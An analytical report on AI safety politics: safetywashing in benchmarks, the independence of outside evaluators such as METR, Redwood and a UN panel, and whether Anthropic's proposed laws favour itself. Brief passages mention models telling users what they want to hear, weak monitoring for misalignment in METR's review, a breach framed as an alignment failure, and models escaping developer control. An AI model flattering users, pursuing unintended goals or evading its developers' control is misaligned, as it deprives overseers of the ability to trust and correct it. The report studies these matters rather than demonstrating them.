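The warnings also create problems for companies. A company that says its next model might help a novice build a biological weapon invites government inspection and makes it awkward to release the model without expensive precautions. A company that only wanted to look powerful could avoid these problems by promoting its test scores instead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety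 practices into law.

But the costs depend on which danger a company talks about. Rules to prevent catastrophe mostly affect the few most capable models, and the companies that make those can afford to comply. They may also gain if the rules burden smaller rivals. A rule against chatbots that keep lonely people talking would reduce revenue at once. A company could therefore sincerely fear catastrophe and still be glad that legislators are discussing it instead of addictive chatbots. The absence of papers on addiction is consistent with this, but lack of access to data could explain it just as well.

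### When better models pass for safer ones

Safetywashing is presenting work as progress on safety when it mainly improves a product or a company's reputation. Ren, Basart and colleagues, who studied it in *Safetywashing* (2024), suspected that many safety benchmarks really measure how capable a model is. If so, a company could raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, then announce that it had made AI safer.

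To check, they first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They put the models' results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, on the same scale and calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

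Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. Spearman's formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides by *n*(*n*² − 1), which is 120 for five models, and subtracts the result from 1, giving a correlation of 0.8. A safety test can therefore swap two pairs of neighbouring models and still give a buyer little information beyond the capability ranking.

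| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving helpful answers (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting human-written tricks to get around safeguards | −31% |
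| Avoiding harm in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They cite Google DeepMind, which had reported a high score on part of a bias test as evidence of safety. The test's designers had included that part only to check whether models could answer questions when given enough information, and scores on it had a 77% correlation with capability.

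A property with a high correlation can still be important. People are better off, for example, with a model that avoids common misconceptions. But if truthfulness improves whenever companies build bigger models, which they will do anyway, a donor who pays specifically for it gets little in return. The money is needed for the problems in the bottom rows of the table, because those got worse as models improved.

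Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public pressure. And researchers who work on capability describe it as safety because the grantmaker funds safety work. In this last case the researchers mislead the grantmaker, which is the reverse of the usual worry about funders.

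Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their results reflected poorly on benchmarks for alignment and for *scalable oversight* (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), a popular subject at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who fear an AI catastrophe were evidently willing to say that much of the research meant to prevent one was mislabelled.

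Later studies have found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools, found that a model's general capability is a poor predictor of its score. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tested 15 models in situations that involve human rights, found similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. A company could not easily improve its results on these tests by building a bigger model.

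But a test can be independent of capability and still be a bad test of safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total, and the benchmark's main metric gives no direct credit for recognising a safe one. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, even though those five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

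Whether R-Judge looked like a capability test also depended on the metric. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when safe and unsafe records had equal weight in the score, and 0.16 when only safe records counted. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models. Correlations from small groups of models are therefore fragile, and Ren and colleagues had only 26 models, many of them now very old.

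The benchmarks also ranked models differently. The small model Llama 3.1 8B came first out of 18 on a test of refusing harmful tasks and last at recognising safe behaviour in R-Judge. A company that can choose among such tests can usually find one on which its model does well.

Companies may not take published safety benchmarks very seriously. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who develop such benchmarks. Those in industry said they evaluated their own models using user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, instead of published benchmarks. One thought that companies often develop and publicise benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Five interviews can't show how common this is, but if it is common, donors who fund public benchmarks are mostly paying for material that companies use in their announcements.

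### Two international agendas

Governments have tried to set priorities more publicly. The International AI Safety Report goes back to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders asked for shared evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the staff who run it. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and none of the named writers was listed as working for a frontier AI company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 18 businesses that reviewed a draft, but the writers had the final say, according to Bengio and colleagues.

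The report's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped them as separate topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. It still covers jobs, fraud and sexual images made without consent. Critics who fear that catastrophic risks are crowding out other subjects could fairly cite this decision, although it followed a consultation and the companies had no formal part in writing the report. Whether the dropped topics get less attention overall depends on how well the UN panel covers them.

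The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which lists research priorities for AI safety, gave companies a much larger role. It came out of a conference that Singapore's government held in May. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, sat on the steering committee. The more than 100 contributors included Jaan Tallinn and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. The lead writers came from two universities and a Chinese safety organisation. Bengio was also on the steering committee, and one of his report's writers was a lead writer of the Consensus.

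Company influence does not always push research away from harm in everyday use. The Singapore list includes child sexual abuse imagery and models that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs. It also calls for real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with a cautious, gradual release as for a new drug. That would be expensive for the companies whose employees contributed to the list.

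But listing a topic does not commit anyone to fund it. The Consensus also appeals to mutual interest, because rivals can often share safety research without giving up much competitive advantage. This is a sensible way to get OpenAI and Huawei to agree, but it is less likely to produce a call for research that might show one of them should withdraw its main product.

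## Are the outside evaluators of AI companies independent?

A reader who doubts a paper about chatbots and propaganda can often repeat the test on a public model. The public can't test Anthropic's unreleased models or read the company's internal records of what went wrong, so it relies on *third-party evaluators*, organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, is one of the most prominent, and critics have attacked its independence more than once since September 2026.

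### What evaluators need from the companies

An evaluator has to use the model, often before the public can, and thorough testing would be expensive at normal prices. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens". Companies charge for their models by the token, which is a small piece of text. METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that stopped providing them would also make METR's other work more expensive.

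An evaluator also needs confidential documents to check a company's safety claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

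Access to a company's models can create more dependence than money does. If a foundation stops paying METR, another foundation can step in, but only Anthropic can give access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Suppose an evaluator expects to review a company five more times and thinks a harsh verdict has a one in five chance of ending the relationship. A harsh verdict would then mean one fewer future review on average. An evaluator who believes these reviews protect the public might soften a sentence in the report to avoid losing one, so a conscientious evaluator could be more tempted than a cynical one.

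AI companies also depend on their evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators, giving METR as an example, so removing METR after a bad review would be embarrassing. But Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to several others. Having more evaluators means more people are checking, but it also makes each evaluator easier to replace.

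Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. The operational part is harder to meet for a team that uses Anthropic's desks and computers for as long as the company allows.

### Who pays METR

METR lives mainly on donations. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a programme housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other named supporters are:

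- the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard, Sijbrandij, LaCentra-Sumerlin and Astralis foundations
- Schmidt Sciences and Expa.org
- the UK's AI Security Institute
- pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden
- donors acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)
- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and others including David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field and Steve Newman

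It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. The list gives no amounts and mentions "many others", but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on it.

METR has tightened its rules on donations from employees of AI companies. In an older fundraising post, it was open to them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, accepts such money and discloses it. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. METR could have accepted money from both sources under its old rule but would now refuse it.

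On conflicts of interest in general, METR promises to reduce them where it can and to disclose the rest in the report concerned.

### The accusation of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, after Amodei had proposed METR as an evaluator, Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. He argued that METR cannot risk hurting Anthropic because the foundations that back METR and its allies depend on Anthropic's shares rising in value. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

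| Link in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz has a large stake in Anthropic | Holds. The New York Times reported that his investment was likely worth billions |
| Good Ventures owns the stake, which grew from $500 million to $7.7 billion in about 16 months and is most of its portfolio | Rests on Bass's own figures. The value is plausible, at about 0.5% of Anthropic's listing valuation |
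| Good Ventures or Coefficient funds METR | No sign of current funding. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Other funders of METR get money from investors in Anthropic | Holds for SFF, though the amount is unknown |
| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | False as to money. METR does use free tokens from AI companies |

The third link matters most, because Good Ventures' shares can hardly influence an evaluator that gets nothing from Good Ventures. The $1.5 million from Coefficient is a small sum and was given four years ago.

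Bass's case would have been stronger if he had started with Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor who was SFF's only funder until 2026. METR has very probably received some of his money. If METR also received a grant in the 2026 round, some of that money could be Moskovitz's. Unless the amounts are published, outsiders can't tell whether SFF provides 1% of METR's budget or 30%.

Even so, METR would probably survive Anthropic's collapse. The Pew and Packard fortunes come from oil and computer hardware, and the British government doesn't depend on the value of Anthropic's shares. Bass also looks only at Anthropic, but the same question applies to METR's work with Google DeepMind. METR has carried out pilot assessments with the company while taking money from Schmidt Sciences, whose founders got rich from Google.

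Another problem with Bass's theory is that METR's verdicts can't test it, because it fits any verdict. If METR calls an Anthropic model safe, he can say METR is protecting the share price. If METR calls the model dangerous, he can say it is feeding the alarm that, on his account, makes Anthropic's models look powerful and wins METR more work.

### Does Coefficient's promise cover the old shares?

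Five weeks after the accusation, Coefficient announced its promise to give away shares from its AI investments. Against Malaria Foundation, which will receive the shares, says Coefficient wants to invest because for-profit companies do some important safety work. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

The charity's announcement applies "going forward" to "future equity", so it excludes Moskovitz's older Anthropic shares, which are probably worth many times more than everything the new policy will cover. The policy prevents new conflicts of interest but does not resolve the existing one that Bass complained about.

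Giving the shares away may not completely remove Coefficient's interest in their price, either. Coefficient has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, and made its largest grant to it in August 2026. If the donated shares rise in value by $100 million, the charity will need less from Coefficient, which could then spend more elsewhere. This is a much weaker interest than owning the shares, and probably too weak to worry about.

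### Jobs and friendships

METR's personal ties to AI companies are probably closer than its financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and praises METR's candour, but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks a similar rule would probably require METR to withdraw too.

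A rule that strict would be hard to apply in such a small field. METR explained in an old fundraising post that it needs people who understand the latest safety research, so it has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier companies and compete with what those companies pay. Anyone METR wants to hire is likely to have friends at Anthropic and to be someone Anthropic would want to hire too.

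Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one of the people who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The question in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, so METR could correctly answer no. Readers know about the talks because METR disclosed them anyway.

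In another case, METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others, credits Tom Cunningham, who had come to METR from OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his old job, which he would have had to declare under PNAS's four-year rule. His history could make him harder on OpenAI as easily as softer, and readers who know about it can allow for either.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop an AI company's rival from controlling its evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But if Anthropic still holds its stake, it owns part of a company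 that is examining its main competitor from the inside.

Gyges's other objection is that METR has too few staff and no power. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This is a good reason not to mistake METR for a regulator, but it is a separate matter from bias, since METR could be impartial and still be unable to stop anything. METR made a similar point years ago, when it said that its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI had been informal pilots and that it had no formal arrangements for access.

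### What METR's criticism of Anthropic shows

METR's published verdicts are better evidence about its independence than its funders or friends. It reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk three times in 2026.

The first review, in May, concerned Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report along the lines described in the update.

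The second review, published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

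An evaluator that could not risk hurting Anthropic would be unlikely to write this a month before the company's shares went on sale. An agreement based on weak capabilities is also of limited use to Anthropic, because it stops applying as the models improve.

The verdict still doesn't prove that METR is free of bias. Its main conclusion, that risk was low, was the one Anthropic wanted, and criticism in the details can make such a conclusion more believable. In the invented example from the start of this report, a neutral evaluator issues warnings twice as often as a lenient one. Someone who initially thought METR equally likely to be neutral or lenient should be 67% confident that it is neutral after one critical review, and 89% after three. But 89% is too high for METR, because its reviews are not three separate tests. They were all written by the same organisation, with the same friends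 and the same hope of future access.

Comparing reviews of different companies would be more informative. METR could review similar claims from OpenAI and Anthropic, and people who didn't know which company each review was about could score the reviews for harshness. A consistent difference could reveal favouritism, but the scorers would also have to judge how good each company's evidence was, since one company may deserve more criticism.

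Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. This counts in favour of both organisations, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have vetoed a less favourable review.

By November METR had better terms and much deeper access. It could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely.

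METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it also reaches a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, finding it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The two autumn reviews suggest a trade-off. In October METR had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and readers could see the whole review. In November METR saw far more, but readers could not see most of the best evidence. Deeper access probably makes an evaluator's conclusions more accurate, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator more, so job talks and friendships matter more.

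### Redwood and SaferAI

Bass's accusation fits Redwood Research, METR's partner in the OpenAI investigation, much better than it fits METR. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filings cited in the anonymous essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its savings. In November 2025, according to TNW, Coefficient awarded it $36,566,000, enough for more than 12 years at the 2024 rate of spending.

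The fall may look worse than it was, because charities often record a grant for several years' work in the year they receive it. The remaining $6.5 million in assets would have lasted about two more years. A large grant can protect Redwood while the money lasts, since the donor can't easily take it back over one unwelcome report. The pressure comes when the grant runs out and Redwood has to ask the same funder for another.

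In the OpenAI case, Redwood's funding gives readers more reason to worry that Redwood was too harsh on the company than that it was too kind. Working with METR, which has other funders, gave some protection against this. But the two groups are not entirely separate, since METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation as Redwood's chief scientist, among its technical staff.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, needs less from the companies because it rates 12 of them against 65 published criteria. Its main funder is Tallinn. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and advises on projects that include the rating method, and Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings. According to the same essay, SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

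SaferAI has also downgraded Anthropic repeatedly, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The essay cites this as a sign that the ratings are not simply friendly, which is fair. But an investor may care more about a company's rank than its score. If every company scores badly, a downgrade that leaves Anthropic in first place does little to help its competitors. Outsiders should therefore check the ranking. Using the published criteria, someone with no tie to Tallinn or Anthropic could rescore the 12 companies without anyone's permission and see whether Anthropic still ranks first.

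### The United Nations panel

An evaluator paid by governments might seem to avoid these problems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. The panel assesses evidence about AI models but does not test them for companies. In September 2026, it published a brief on the Hugging Face breach.

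That month Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio also has an indirect tie to both companies. He is co-president of LawZero, whose grant from Britain's Alignment Project came from a pool that includes their money. The companies seem to have had no say in the award, so it is a weak reason to expect him to favour them. Readers of the panel's brief on OpenAI should still be able to learn about the grant from the panel.

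Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that in July the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of its members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel, the IPCC, keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

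Part of the reason is political. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the governments that set up the AI panel could not agree on detailed principles for it, so the founding document does not set out how to make its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, all member states meet to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

Another criticism, made by Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, is that the panel's brief treats the breach mainly as a failure to align a model, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight that existing ideas of liability could deal with. A panel that wanted to spare OpenAI might prefer the technical explanation, but so might an honest panel led by someone who has spent years on the technical problem. The text of the brief doesn't show which was the case.

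Even with public funding, the panel depends on the companies for facts. It warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

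## Do AI companies use safety to win favourable laws?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make every frontier AI company let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has already done with METR. Critics think laws like this would mainly protect Anthropic from competition. Economists have long had an explanation for why a company would ask the government to regulate it.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can keep newcomers out of a market, hold back substitutes or fix prices, which a company can rarely do alone. Butter producers, for example, wanted the state to suppress margarine. Each shopper loses very little from such a law, so has hardly any reason to fight it, while each producer gains enough to pay for lobbyists.

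Bruce Yandle, another economist, added moral campaigners to this account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Many places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors once a week. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. A politician could repeat the Baptists' arguments in public and please the bootleggers too.

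In AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies whose rivals would suffer under a safety law. The same person can be both. Yandle's story doesn't show whether the ban was a good idea, since closing the shops may well have reduced drinking.

The bootleggers' profit often depends on the details of a rule. In 1977 the United States Congress in effect required new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, which many plants could have achieved more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. The scrubber requirement helped eastern mines that sold high-sulphur coal keep their customers. An AI safety law could likewise have a good aim but contain a clause that mostly helps one company.

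### Fixed costs and small competitors

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on risk assessments. A firm with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the assessments, while a firm with $20 million would spend 25%. If the smaller firm normally makes a $2 million profit, the law would leave it with a $3 million loss, and it would probably close or sell itself.

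The large firm may gain more from the law than it loses. Suppose the law drives ten such small firms out of business, and their combined sales were $200 million a year. If a tenth of those sales move to the large firm at a 30% profit margin, it gains $6 million a year, more than the law costs it.

Now suppose the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. The small firms pay nothing and stay in business, so the large firm spends its $5 million without driving them out. If it wanted the law only to get rid of small competitors, it would now oppose the law or lobby against the exemption. The large firm might keep some advantage, because a few customers may refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't done the assessments. A firm that grows past the threshold also has to spend $5 million, but by then that is only 1% of its revenue.

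Some rules cost a business more as it grows. If a law delays new models and the delay costs every firm 1% of its revenue, the large firm loses 20 times what the assessments cost it.

| Rule | Cost to a firm earning $10bn | Cost to a firm earning $20m |
|---|---|---|
| $5m of assessments for every developer | $5m (0.05%) | $5m (25%) |
| The same, with an exemption below $500m | $5m (0.05%) | Nothing |
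| A delay that costs 1% of revenue | $100m (1%) | $0.2m (1%) |

A law that exempts small developers is harder to use against competitors, but it may miss some of the danger. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

### Amodei's five proposals

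On 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main clauses:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
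- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
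- The law would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei would combine these rules with measures against competitors abroad. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), these measures include strict controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

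The burden of these proposals would fall unevenly:

| Proposal | Burden on rivals | Burden on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A new cost for any frontier company that does not already do them | Small, since it already publishes risk reports |
| Testing, with a power to block | Could stop a model's release | The same, and greatest when it has the most capable model |
| Embedded evaluators | A loss of secrecy for companies that have none | Small, since it already has some |
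| Waiting period | Depends on whether models that merely catch up have to wait | A wait at least four times as long as its voluntary one |
| Industry-wide pace | Makes it harder to overtake the leader | Makes it harder to extend a lead |
| Chip controls and distillation crackdown | Heavy for Chinese developers and for anyone who copies leading models | Little, and it protects Anthropic's models from copying |

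David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report that he said big companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. His argument matches the first row of the worked example, and the arithmetic is right.

But whether Sacks's objection applies depends on how the law defines a frontier model. A firm that adapts an existing model to sort a hospital's invoices is not training one of the most capable models, and Amodei's main clauses concern frontier models and their developers. Sacks would have a strong case if Congress wrote a definition loose enough to cover that firm, but if the threshold were high, few of the firms he worries about would pay anything.

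Some people who want strict rules share part of his worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The clauses on assessments and evaluators would give Anthropic a modest advantage over other large companies, because they would make those companies pay for things Anthropic already does. These rivals can easily afford the expense, however. Having to write more reports would hardly make OpenAI fall behind, though the company might dislike letting in outside evaluators.

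The waiting period could hurt Anthropic much more, depending on how the law is worded. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier". If the law used the same test, the leader would do nearly all the waiting, and a company that merely caught up might not have to wait. Amodei says the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a 90-day wait could use up much of a lead. If every company instead had to wait after each of its own new models, the leader would probably keep its place.

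The limit on the industry's pace is more ambiguous. Companies that slow down together can spend less on the race without losing their positions, but competition law makes it risky for them to agree to do so. A law would remove that risk, and all of them could benefit even if it exempted every small firm, which gives them the kind of reason to want regulation that Stigler described.

A company that sincerely thought the race was dangerous would ask for a law that binds everyone, and so would a company using safety to gain an advantage. If a company slows down alone, it loses customers and staff to rivals who don't, and the danger remains. Amodei makes this argument in a passage Stanton quotes, warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, and VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement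 by December. Asking for a binding law is therefore weak evidence of either motive.

The restrictions on distillation look most like something a bootlegger would want, because they directly protect Anthropic's main product and would burden its competitors. They also have a safety argument behind them, since whoever copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards. The industry is divided. In July, Microsoft organised an open letter defending distillation and *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. It had 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and later OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic did not sign, and said separately that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The signatories had interests too. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips to people who run such models.

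Two other parts of Amodei's essay, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), count against the charge of capture. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that wanted the law to protect it would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic would rather deal with one set of rules than with 50, and it has a lot of money to lose in court.

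### How much has Anthropic given up?

Anthropic has also taken some costly steps that no law required. Amodei said the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and called the delay "very substantial".

Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown, modelled how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He calls these estimates very uncertain.

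Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A six-week delay could cost Anthropic a lot of sales while hardly changing when dangerous systems arrive, since its researchers keep working in the meantime. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up some money for safety, but poor evidence that the sacrifice achieves much.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Reuters figures cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, or expected Congress to do nothing. The rise could also reflect unrelated news.

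### The draft bill

The documents a company's lobbyists give lawmakers may reveal more than its chief executive's essays. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms.

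Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Politico noted that the language resembles California's. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks that companies must plan for, while the draft used them to limit when the government could act.

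AI companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. This would prevent the crudest kind of bias, but the hope of being hired again could still bias evaluators.

The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had said in June that such *preemption* should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters like child safety and consumer protection. Another frontier developer went further in a blueprint that month, proposing to write several states' safety laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

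Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He wrote that the draft read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Transformer published this criticism even though its main funder, Coefficient, has close ties to Anthropic.

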